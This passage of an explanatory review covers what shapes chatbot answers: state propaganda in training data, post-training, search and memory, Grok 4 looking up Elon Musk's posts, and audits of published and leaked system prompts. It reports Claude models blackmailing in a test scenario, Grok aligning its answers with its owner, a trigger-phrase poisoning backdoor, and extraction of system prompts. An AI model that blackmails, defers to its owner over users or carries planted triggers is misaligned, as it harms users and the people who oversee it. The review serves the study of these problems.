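If commercial models absorbed the articles in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated the answers into a single language and showed the unlabelled pairs to nine research assistants. The assistants judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 per cent. When another model judged the answers, larger models had larger gaps (88.2 per cent for Claude Opus and 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet). Questions from real users gave similar results.

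The final study covered 37 countries whose main language has at least 70 per cent of its speakers there. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government when asked in its own language instead of English. This is only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. The gap between Chinese and English also has other possible causes, such as a generally warmer tone about China in Chinese text, or differences in post-training. The Llama experiment makes state media a credible cause, since scripted articles had more effect than other Chinese text, but it can't tell us how much of the gap in a commercial model they explain. The commercial models in the paper are old by now, though Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the phrase test, the comparison of Chinese and English and the 37-country study with the newest models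 at the time of publication. (Propaganda can also reach an answer through live search, without any training.)

A small amount of text may be enough to implant a behaviour on purpose. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not. Producing gibberish after a trigger is a much narrower behaviour than holding a friendly view of a government, so we can't infer much from this figure about how many articles a state would need.

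### Does post-training override it?

Post-training comes last and aims directly at behaviour, so it might be expected to remove most of these effects, and some evidence supports this. In *Where do LLM values come from?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) tested OLMo 3 after each stage of training and found that its values kept shifting. Supervised fine-tuning made it safer, and direct preference optimisation then made it less safe. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) tracked how OLMo 2 described itself during pretraining and found no overall change across four trillion tokens, although the text contained the chatbot transcripts that were supposed to teach the behaviour. Post-training also made models from several families worse at matching how people behave, according to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, it removed most of the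 differences in traits such as narcissism.

Other habits from pretraining persist through later training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separated the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning data and chance on models' cognitive biases, and found that pretraining was the main cause. Post-training can also pass on tendencies from pretraining, because the models that score replies in reinforcement learning are usually built from pretrained language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* found that these scoring models keep differences in values from the models they are built on, whichever preference data they train on afterwards. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), the final part of pretraining affected how much a model's learned refusals weakened during later training.

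Most of the controlled experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights, far smaller than those behind leading chatbots. The main exception is Kutasov and colleagues' work on Claude. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining when it acted as an agent in the blackmail scenario. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the Claude character.

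They then trained a base model further on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. With a large enough set of these texts, blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent of cases. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But post-training could work as well or better. Training on three million tokens of chats in which Claude gives users advice on ethical problems cut the average rate of misbehaviour across three such scenarios from 22 to about 1 per cent.

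These results are compatible if post-training overrides pretraining in situations close enough to its examples, while pretraining still affects behaviour elsewhere. Acting as an agent with tools was too different from Claude 4's safety chats, and questions in Chinese may have been too different from the English post-training that Waight and colleagues gave Llama. This reading is plausible, but nobody has tested it across many kinds of situation.

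Anthropic has publicly made a stronger claim. In a post quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said it believed the original source of the blackmail was internet text that portrays AI as evil. The experiments show that good stories reduce the behaviour, but not that bad ones caused it. To test that, Anthropic would have to pretrain a comparable model without the bad stories. Tice and colleagues did this with a small model. After post-training, it made misaligned choices 31 per cent of the time without a system prompt, compared with 35 per cent for the model trained on unfiltered text.

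## How do search results, documents and memory change the answers?

Besides what it learned in training, a chatbot can draw on text that it looks up. The formula for a reply treats this retrieved text $r$ as given, but a model with a search tool often helps to choose it, because it writes the query $q$:

$$q \sim p_\theta(q \mid s, m, h, u), \qquad r = \text{Search}(q), \qquad y \sim p_\theta(y \mid s, m, r, h, u)$$

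The weights and the system prompt therefore affect both what the model searches for and how it uses the results in its reply.

### From the question to the citations

Some products search for every question, while in others the model decides whether to search, based on its training and any instructions in the system prompt. This decision matters a great deal for news. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks chatbots about false claims in circulation. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025, after they had adopted live web search. The share of replies that repeated the false claim rose from 18 to 35 per cent. But if all the other replies corrected the claim, the share of corrections also rose, from 51 to 65 per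 cent. Some of the increase in false answers thus came from chatbots answering questions they would previously have declined.

The model then writes the query, and the user's wording influences it. If someone asks why Ukraine bombed a monastery, the model may write a query that treats the bombing as fact, which will tend to find pages that do the same. One question can also lead to several searches. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Google says its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, work this way.

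Next, the search software ranks the pages or passages. For uploaded documents, a common method turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{d}$, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It then computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbf{q} \cdot \mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}\|}$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Suppose an old page with the library's Sunday hours scores 0.91, and the notice about roof repairs scores 0.86. The old page ranks first, because the score measures similarity and not truth. Web search engines also use signals such as links from other sites and the date. The search company controls the ranking, but anyone who publishes a page can try to influence it.

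The software adds the top results to the context, often as extracts. If the library's chatbot adds only one passage, the model receives the old hours and no sign that a newer notice exists. The company that runs the product chooses how many passages to add and which sites to block. Blocking a site doesn't always keep out its claims. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports on the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin websites run from Moscow. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the sites in March 2025 but then used the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network.

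Finally, the model writes the answer, usually with citations. The citations can be wrong even when the search worked. NPR cites researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. In another case, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Few readers would notice such errors. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that only 4 per cent of people in a Reuters Institute survey said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original sources, compared with 19 per cent for search engines.

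### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt by asking whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanding a one-word answer.

Grok displayed an outline of its reasoning, in which it wrote that it had no personal opinions, but that the question was controversial and a search might help. It searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict, then searched X, Musk's social network, for posts from his account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts. According to the outline, Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok answered "Israel".

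Other users saw the same pattern with abortion and US immigration, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025). The data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of the 64 citations in the answer Grok gave him on Israel and Palestine were about Musk, according to *Grok searches for Elon Musk's opinion before answering tough questions*. The behaviour wasn't consistent, though. When one user asked Willison's question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine".

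Grok repeated its system prompt on request, and neither the prompt nor the instructions for its search tool mentioned Musk. For controversial questions that needed a search, the prompt called for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders", so a search for one man's posts went against it.

Willison guessed that Grok looked for Musk's views when asked for its own because it knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. To test this, he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support". Grok then ran three web searches and two searches on X, and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for each side, ignoring the request for one word. A single reply to each wording is weak evidence, since replies vary, but the difference is what we would expect if he were right.

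On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation, saying the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI also described a similar fault. When asked for its surname, Grok searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". This explains the searches, but not why Grok's reasoning treated agreement with its owner as a goal. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes a line of that reasoning, "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". The goal could have come from pretraining text about Musk and xAI, or from something that post-training rewarded.

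xAI changed the prompt, as it had after other incidents that year. It added that responses must stem from "independent analysis, not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". As Willison (2025) recorded, a separate edit told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, behaviour or preferences, and to avoid searching in these cases. xAI later appended the words "even when asked". The first line is about how to form an answer, while the second tries to prevent the search. Like OpenAI's goblin line, both work only in products that use the edited prompt.

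### When a document contradicts the model

If the model learned in training that Millbrook Library opens on Sundays, the notice about roof repairs should override this. But if a web page gives ten times the usual dose of a drug, the model should rely on what it learned. *ClashEval* (Wu et al., 2024) measured how well the models of the time told such cases apart, by comparing each model's own answer with the answer in a document it received. The table covers questions on which only one of the two answers was right.

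| Model | Document wrong: model followed it | Document wrong: model kept its own answer | Document right: model followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |

All five followed right documents more often than wrong ones, so they were not just copying. Whether documents helped overall depends on how often they are right. Let $\pi$ be the share of these disagreements in which the document is right. GPT-4o's accuracy is then $0.903\pi + 0.327(1-\pi)$, while a model that ignored all documents would score $1-\pi$. Reading documents therefore helped GPT-4o only if they were right in more than about 43 per cent of the disagreements. For Claude Opus the threshold is about 32 per cent. A real library's website would easily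 pass either threshold, but the search results for a new piece of propaganda might not.

These models are long out of date, but newer ones still have the problem. *Task Matters* (2025) includes results for GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. On tasks that required an answer from the supplied passage, the model's score fell by about 31 points when the passage implausibly contradicted what the model had learned. On tasks that required learned knowledge, contradictory passages also lowered the score, and plausible ones lowered it more. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a fall in GPT-5.2's accuracy on such tasks from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent when it received a highly plausible false passage. The same model can therefore rely too much on its training in one task and too much on the document in another. Even a better model probably could not avoid the second mistake entirely,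 because a well-written false report about a recent event may look just like a true one.

The quality and amount of the text also affect the answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* compares older experiments with apparently conflicting results. In one, researchers swapped a name in a single passage, and the model kept its learned answer 47 per cent of the time. In another, the contradicting passage was fluent, and models followed it 96 per cent of the time. With 50 to 100 passages, models gave the learned answer less than 3.6 per cent of the time. This suggests why a propagandist might publish the same claim on many sites, because a search could then return several passages that agree.

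Some researchers looking for the parts of a model that settle these conflicts found attention heads (small units that pass information between tokens) that seemed to favour either the context or learned knowledge. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites later work by Li and colleagues, in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. Turning a single head up or down is therefore not a reliable way to make a model give more or less weight to its documents.

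### Planted and unreliable sources

The best-known audit of planted sources is NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33 per cent of the time. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the test used 15 false narratives that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. Because NewsGuard picked claims that the network was promoting, the figure is a poor guide to how chatbots answer ordinary questions. A chatbot can also repeat such a claim without drawing on a Pravda site, since other websites and social media may carry it.

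In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, the rates for individual chatbots ranged from 10 per cent for Claude to 57 per cent for Inflection's Pi, with Gemini at 17 per cent and ChatGPT at 40. The published rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 replies per chatbot, so Claude's rate would come from only three replies. For the January 2026 audit, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives an overall rate of more than 28 per cent across 11 chatbots tested on 10 false claims.

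In mid-July 2026, NPR, the American public broadcaster, worked with NewsGuard to test chatbots and ordinary search engines on 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. They wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each narrative, and NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that 12 of the 180 chatbot replies (7 per cent) failed to challenge the claim, compared with 18 of 120 pages of search results (15 per cent). The remaining chatbot replies were muddled, for example repeating the claim and adding a doubt near the end.

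A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. A user could still have clicked on a bad link on a page that passed, so this lenient standard may understate the chatbots' advantage. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines, although Google's summaries answered most questions correctly. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

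Some failures may have more to do with a shortage of good sources than with planted ones. NPR found state-aligned sources more often in Claude's failed replies than in its successful ones. Abu-Fadel reports a separate study by Morgan Wack and other researchers, in which models rejected 93 per cent of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76 per cent of the others. Fact-checkers probably choose stories that other outlets also cover, so the fact-checks may not explain the whole gap. A published fact-check also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got false answers from several models both before and after it published its own articles on the claims.

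The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC studied how chatbots handle ordinary news questions rather than planted claims. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Their journalists judged nearly 3,000 replies (Markowska, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, 2026). They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of replies and sourcing problems in 31 per cent, figures the EBU was still citing in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Major accuracy problems affected 20 per cent of replies, and Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its replies, largely because of poor sourcing (EBU, 2025).

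The EBU's 45 per cent and NPR's 7 per cent don't conflict, because a reply can have a poor citation without repeating propaganda. The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since chatbots compete with them for audiences and the EBU uses the study to argue for regulation. But Markowska's organisation repeated the study in Poland and got similar results in January 2026. Chatbots seemed no more accurate on elections in a larger American test. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots, and nearly 36 per cent of their answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

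Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes, launched in October 2025 and has raised a different worry, that chatbots will repeat each other's mistakes. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times* describes a test by The Guardian in which ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to more than a dozen questions. ChatGPT cited it on obscure subjects, such as an Iranian phone company's links to the government, but not when asked about well-known falsehoods about the attack on the US Capitol. In one answer, ChatGPT repeated debunked claims about a historian's work as an expert witness.

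Larger counts suggest that such citations are uncommon. The marketing data company Ahrefs found Grokipedia in about 263,000 ChatGPT replies to 13.6 million prompts, or 1.9 per cent, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns*. Another company, Profound, put it at 0.01 to 0.02 per cent of ChatGPT's daily citations. Even if each reply had ten citations, Ahrefs's figure would be about ten times Profound's, so the results probably depend heavily on which prompts each company collects. In October 2026, Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* gave newer Ahrefs counts of 356,200 AI citations for Grokipedia and 24.9 million for Wikipedia. The age of Grokipedia's text may become a bigger problem than the number of citations. Techdirt relays a finding by Lawfare that Grokipedia had effectively stopped accepting updates in April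 2026, so a chatbot that cites it may be passing on outdated information.

Counting the sources a chatbot cites cannot show which step of retrieval caused a political slant. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that nearly 99 per cent of the sources chatbots cited in a fact-checking test were generally credible, but that the mix leaned left. The researchers could not tell whether the slant came from the models, the search software or what is available on the web.

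### Memory

Stored memory works in a similar way, except that the text comes from the user's past conversations. The software or the model selects what to save and writes a note. In a later conversation, the software adds some or all of the notes to the context. The company designs this process, and users influence it by what they say and, where the product allows it, by editing or deleting notes.

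Suppose two people ask Millbrook Library's chatbot for a book about the Second World War. The first once told the chatbot that she teaches eight-year-olds, and it saved a note of this. It now recommends a children's novel to her and a thick history to the other user, although the weights, the system prompt and the question are the same. If the chatbot searches the catalogue, the note can also lead it to search for "children's books about the Second World War", so the two users get different search results.

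An error can enter at each step. If the teacher was only covering for a colleague that week, the note is misleading, and she may keep getting children's books until someone deletes it. A correct note can also turn up where it is irrelevant. Neumann and colleagues' experiments suggest what this might do. In them, stating the user's identity changed how models described other groups and ranked cases for help. The experiments put the identity in a prompt and didn't test a memory feature, so the size of the effect may differ. But a remembered religion or political opinion also reaches the model as a sentence in the context, and the user may have forgotten mentioning it.

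## Which system prompts are public, and what do they contain?

Most companies don't publish their chatbots' system prompts, although a prompt would be easier to publish than almost anything else that shapes the replies. It is ordinary, readable text and contains no users' conversations.

Anthropic has published the most. It released the prompt for Claude 3 as a one-off in March 2024. Since August 2024 it has published the prompts for its web and mobile apps, along with a log of changes, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety. In *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*, ITPro called this a rare move and suggested that it might pressure OpenAI to do the same. Some passages in the prompts have little to do with values or manners. In the prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison quoted in August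 2026, Anthropic tells the model that US export controls made the company suspend two other models for nearly three weeks that June. The suspension happened after Claude's training data ended, so without the passage the model might deny it.

xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub in May 2025, after an employee's unauthorised edit had embarrassed the company. By November the repository covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the Grok account that replies to people on X, a feature that explains posts, and text that xAI adds to requests through its API. xAI's staff uploaded the files by hand, as Willison noted in July 2025, so the repository could fall behind the product. In 2026 he called Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. This conflicts with the institute's findings on xAI, unless he doesn't count xAI as a major lab or had stopped treating its repository as a proper record.

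OpenAI does roughly the opposite of Anthropic, publishing the prompts of its coding tool, Codex, but not ChatGPT's. People found the line about goblins in Codex's public files. When OpenAI added a command in April 2026 that keeps Codex working towards a goal, Willison could read the two prompt files that the command seems mainly to rely on. Anthropic's Claude Code is closed source, and Willison got its prompt in October 2025 by intercepting it. Mistral, a French company, released the prompts of its coding tool Vibe along with the source code. Programmers can therefore often read their tools' instructions when users of the same company's chatbot can't. OpenAI doesn't seem to guard ChatGPT's prompts very closely, though. After ChatGPT gained a study mode in July 2025, Willison asked it for the prompt in several ways and got the same text each time.

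Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai have released the weights of leading models, and anyone who runs those weights can choose the prompt. In mid-2025 none of the three disclosed the prompts of its own hosted service. The table below combines the Future of Life Institute's findings on prompts from November 2025 with a list of signatories to a European code of practice. The list comes from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026.

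| Company | Publishes its chatbot's system prompt | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Signed |
| xAI | Yes | Signed the safety and security chapter |
| OpenAI | No | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | No | Signed |
| Meta | No | Declined |
| DeepSeek | No | No public stance |
| Z.ai | No | No public stance |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No public stance |

### Duties to disclose

The European code for general-purpose AI models comes closest to a general duty to disclose a system prompt. Under Measure 7.1 of its safety and security chapter, a company explains in a document called the Model Report how it intends its model to operate. The report must include the system prompt and set out the principles the model should follow, how the model should rank principles and instructions, and the topics on which it should refuse. The code is not legally binding, but companies can use it to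 show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The Model Report goes to the EU's AI Office, so OpenAI and Google can include their prompts in it without making them public. The measure also refers to "the system prompt" as if a model had only one, but a model that thousands of companies use through an API runs under thousands of prompts. Its developer presumably wouldn't report the ones its customers wrote, such as Millbrook Library's.

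In the United States, the rules on disclosing system prompts concern what the federal government buys. Under Executive Order 14319, from July 2025, a company can disclose its system prompt as one way to show that its model meets the order's ideological neutrality requirements. The budget office's memo M-26-04 tells agencies how to apply the order to their purchases. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) mentions government mandates that require AI vendors to disclose system prompts to show compliance. Showing a prompt to a purchasing agency doesn't necessarily make it public.

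### Where leaked prompts come from

Since most companies don't publish their system prompts, research on commercial prompts relies mainly on leaked ones. People get a chatbot to repeat its instructions, then post the result in collections on GitHub. But a chatbot can produce a false but plausible prompt. To guard against this, maintainers of these collections told Lin and colleagues, they repeat the extraction in separate chats and check that the text stays the same.

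Lin and colleagues ran a check of their own on the 88 leaked or disclosed prompts they studied. They looked for the same product in other collections and computed

$$\text{Overlap} = \frac{2M}{L_1 + L_2}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the lengths of the two files. Fifty prompts had a counterpart. For 22 of these the overlap was above 70 per cent, and 8 were nearly identical. The other 38 prompts appeared in only one collection.

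A genuine prompt can have a low overlap with another copy. Lin and colleagues' file for Claude Opus 4.6 had 102,000 characters, while another collection's had 237,000 and included full technical descriptions of the tools. Even if the longer file contained every character of the shorter one, the overlap would be only 60 per cent. High overlap doesn't prove that a prompt is genuine or complete, since one collection may have copied from another, and two people who extract the same part of a prompt will both miss the rest.

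### Mostly instructions for tools

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 prompts from 62 companies, gathered from four collections in June and July 2026. About 370 were distinct documents. Only 31 were official publications, all from Anthropic.

They split each prompt into blocks of about a paragraph. Software then assigned each block to the category whose keywords matched it best.

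| Subject of the block | Share of words |
|---|---|
| Tools and procedures | 58.0% |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety | 5.4% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
| Law and copyright | 2.1% |
| Protection against instructions hidden in other text | 0.2% |
| Other | 11.7% |

The classifier makes a lot of mistakes. Patsakis and colleagues checked six blocks from each of the eight categories and found that it had got 35 of the 48 right, or 73 per cent. They used keywords for the check too, not independent human judges. The 73 per cent gives every category the same weight, but the classifier assigned more than half of the words to tools, where it got four of the six blocks right. Weighting the categories by their share of the words lowers the accuracy to about 65 per cent. Even if a third of the text classified as tools belonged elsewhere, tools would still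 account for about 39 per cent of all words, so they are probably the largest category.

The method also undercounts safety text that appears in a paragraph about something else. If Millbrook Library writes a long paragraph on how to use its loans database and ends it with "never show one reader another reader's loans", the whole paragraph counts as tool text.

Prompts would consist mostly of tool instructions even if every company took safety very seriously. Refusals that a model learned in training work without any prompt, but the commands for a particular product's search tool usually have to be in the context, because the tool may not have been part of the model's training. The 5 per cent is therefore not a good measure of how much companies care about safety. Patsakis and colleagues also point out that a single sentence on safety can matter a great deal.

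Companies also use their most forceful wording mainly for practical matters. Of the lines with words such as NEVER, CRITICAL or MUST NOT, 639 were about tools and 56 were about harmful content. This may be because prompt writers use capitals where models keep making mistakes.

Prompts also differ by type of product. One of the researchers read the prompts and labelled each as mainly operational, cautious or truth-seeking. Of the 155 prompts for chat assistants, 152 were cautious or truth-seeking, while every prompt for a coding agent was operational. The prompts of famous chatbots are therefore a poor guide to what system prompts are usually like.

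Many prompts contain instructions that seem to conflict. Patsakis and colleagues found requests for both brevity and thoroughness in 286 of the 407 files, and instructions both to ask clarifying questions and not to ask them in 85. These don't necessarily contradict each other, because a prompt can specify short answers to simple questions and long answers to hard ones.

Companies also share text. If $G_A$ is the set of all five-word sequences in prompt $A$, the share of them that also appear in prompt $B$ is

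$$C(A, B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A|}$$

By this measure, 54 per cent of the prompt for the coding tool RooCode also appeared in the prompt for Cline, another coding tool, which makes sense because RooCode began as a copy of Cline's public code. The figure for Tencent's CodeBuddy was 50 per cent. Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser and Perplexity's browser assistant shared 40 per cent, and readers can't tell from the text whether one company copied the other or both followed a common convention. An instruction in a company's prompt may have been written for someone else's product, so it isn't always good evidence of what the company itself thought about.

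### The same prompt, published and leaked

Patsakis and colleagues had both a published prompt and a leaked one for five Claude models. They counted the words in each and measured containment, which is how much of the published text appeared in the leaked file.

| Model | Published, words | Leaked, words | Published text found in leaked file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
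| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |

The published prompts average 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. On average, 34.5 per cent of the words in a published prompt were about safety, compared with 8.9 per cent in a leaked one. Patsakis and colleagues conclude that public prompts look more focused on safety than their leaked counterparts. This is true of the shares, but the number of safety words goes up:

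$$0.345 \times 3{,}080 \approx 1{,}060 \qquad\qquad 0.089 \times 20{,}215 \approx 1{,}800$$

The leaked prompts thus contain about 70 per cent more text on safety than the published ones. Safety makes up a smaller share of the leaked prompts only because they contain so much more text on other subjects. Most of the published text also appears in the leaked files, which add further safety rules, so there is little evidence here that Anthropic shows the public a stricter prompt than the one it uses.

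By the same arithmetic, an average published prompt has about 530 words on tools and an average leaked one about 11,560. Patsakis and colleagues describe the roughly 17,000 extra words in leaked prompts as tool and protocol material, but by their own percentages only about 11,000 of them are. The remaining several thousand cover other subjects, which might matter more to an auditor than a search tool's commands.

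The exact sizes are uncertain. Anthropic has not confirmed the leaked files, and the classifier's errors affect the safety figures. AI World puts the Fable 5 prompt at around 25,000 words, against 17,501 in the table. The two counts may come from different dates, or from sessions with different tools switched on. Containment for Sonnet 4.6 is so low that the published and leaked texts may belong to different versions. All five pairs come from Anthropic, the only company with a dated official archive in the four collections, so they can't show how much other companies leave out of their published prompts.

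### How much a prompt changes

A dated archive also lets readers measure how much a company rewrites its system prompt from one version to the next. Turnover is the number of words added plus the number deleted, and net growth is the number added minus the number deleted. Replacing a ten-word sentence with a twelve-word one gives a turnover of 22 and a net growth of 2.

| Series of prompts | Average turnover per version | Average net growth |
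|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, published | 1,319 | 362 |
| Claude Opus, published | 1,424 | 585 |
| Claude, leaked | 15,049 | 2,878 |

The leaked Claude prompts appear to change more than ten times as much as the published ones. Patsakis and colleagues sensibly treat this as a sign that the leaked record is unstable. If one person captures a prompt with its tool descriptions and another captures the next version without them, the prompt seems to shrink by thousands of words, even though Anthropic may have deleted nothing.

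Part of the gap, however, is due to length. In the five pairs, the leaked prompts are 6.6 times as long as the published ones, so they have more words to change. After dividing by length, turnover in the leaked prompts is less than twice that in the published ones. This correction is rough because the pairs don't cover the full series, but it makes the leaked record look less hopeless than a factor of ten suggests.

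It also makes the published changes, which Patsakis and colleagues call modest, look bigger. The averages for the Sonnet series imply that Anthropic added about 840 words and deleted about 480 with each new version, in prompts that had reached only about 3,000 words by 2026. A year-old copy of a Claude prompt is therefore a poor guide to the current one, even if it was accurate at the time.

### Instructions that work against users

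Lin and colleagues tried to judge whether the instructions for their 88 products are good for the people using them, which word counts don't measure. Their auditing framework, AISPA, has eight dimensions: openness about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, respect for the user's choices, handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness. They left out instructions that only make the product work and labelled the others as protective or problematic.

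Claude Opus 4.6 first proposed passages and labels. Six trained annotators screened its suggestions, and three experts made the final decisions. The experts kept a problematic label only if all three agreed, because a wrong label could damage a product's reputation.

Almost every product had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 of the 88 had them on all eight dimensions. In 34 products (38.6 per cent), the experts found at least one instruction that works against users. Some are hard to defend, such as one prompt writer's instruction that the model never say it is an AI language model. Another writer told the model to use people's information in replies without explaining this to them. A third banned emotional topics and told the model not to offer guidance even if the user persisted, which could seriously harm someone in distress.

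Others are more debatable. Failures to respect users' choices were the most common problem, affecting 18.2 per cent of products, and many came from coding tools that carry out their plans without asking for confirmation. Some programmers choose such tools because they don't want to approve every step. Lin and colleagues set aside another 29 passages as a grey area. In one, the author tells a companion-like assistant never to end the conversation or suggest ending it.

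The 38.6 per cent is a share of products and doesn't measure how often a user meets such an instruction. Only 74 labels were problematic, compared with 2,346 protective ones. Lin and colleagues also give inconsistent figures for the size of their data and don't explain the difference. They count 3,249 instructions in the abstract, but 1,818 passages and 2,420 entries (each one passage judged on one dimension) in the data section. The detailed results seem to be based on the smaller set, which is the one to use.

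Lin and colleagues report that the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to over 30,000 in 2025, while the average number of protective entries rose from 15.0 to 38.4. The number of entries grew more slowly than the text, so their density fell from about 1.7 per thousand characters to at most 1.3. The same happened in the leaked Claude prompts. The share of products with a problematic instruction fell from 67 per cent in early 2025 to 19 per cent that summer and then rose to 29 per cent. With so few products in each quarter, this trend could easily be noise.

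Anthropic scored best, with 62.3 protective entries per product and 0.1 problematic ones. One of Anthropic's own models made the first selection, and it may have favoured instructions that resemble those in Claude's prompts. The human reviewers could correct this, and Anthropic's prompts are long enough to score well however the entries are counted. Still, repeating the first step with another company's model would be an easy way to check.

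### What users want to see

In July 2025, Neumann and colleagues compiled a larger corpus of 1,309 prompts and asked people what they thought of such texts. The size is a little misleading, because 1,107 of the prompts came from custom versions of ChatGPT that users had set up for one purpose, such as teaching German to beginners. Only 32 came from official channels, and 17 of those were templates and examples from Microsoft's documentation that developers can adapt for their own products.

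Researchers sorted the content of the prompts into seven topics, from the AI's role to the quality of its answers, by reading 41 prompts closely and then analysing the whole corpus with software. All seven topics appeared in both general-purpose and single-purpose prompts. Single-purpose prompts focused more on the AI's role, since a prompt for a German teacher, for example, mostly has to describe the teacher. The role appeared in over 40 per cent of their segments, compared with over 25 per cent in general-purpose prompts.

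In a survey of 109 people, 67.9 per cent definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts, and another 21.1 per cent wanted it in certain situations, such as when the AI gives medical or legal advice. When they chose a form of disclosure, they picked the complete prompt 27 per cent of the time and a summary 23 per cent. Most (72.5 per cent) also thought the security risks of disclosure were a valid concern.

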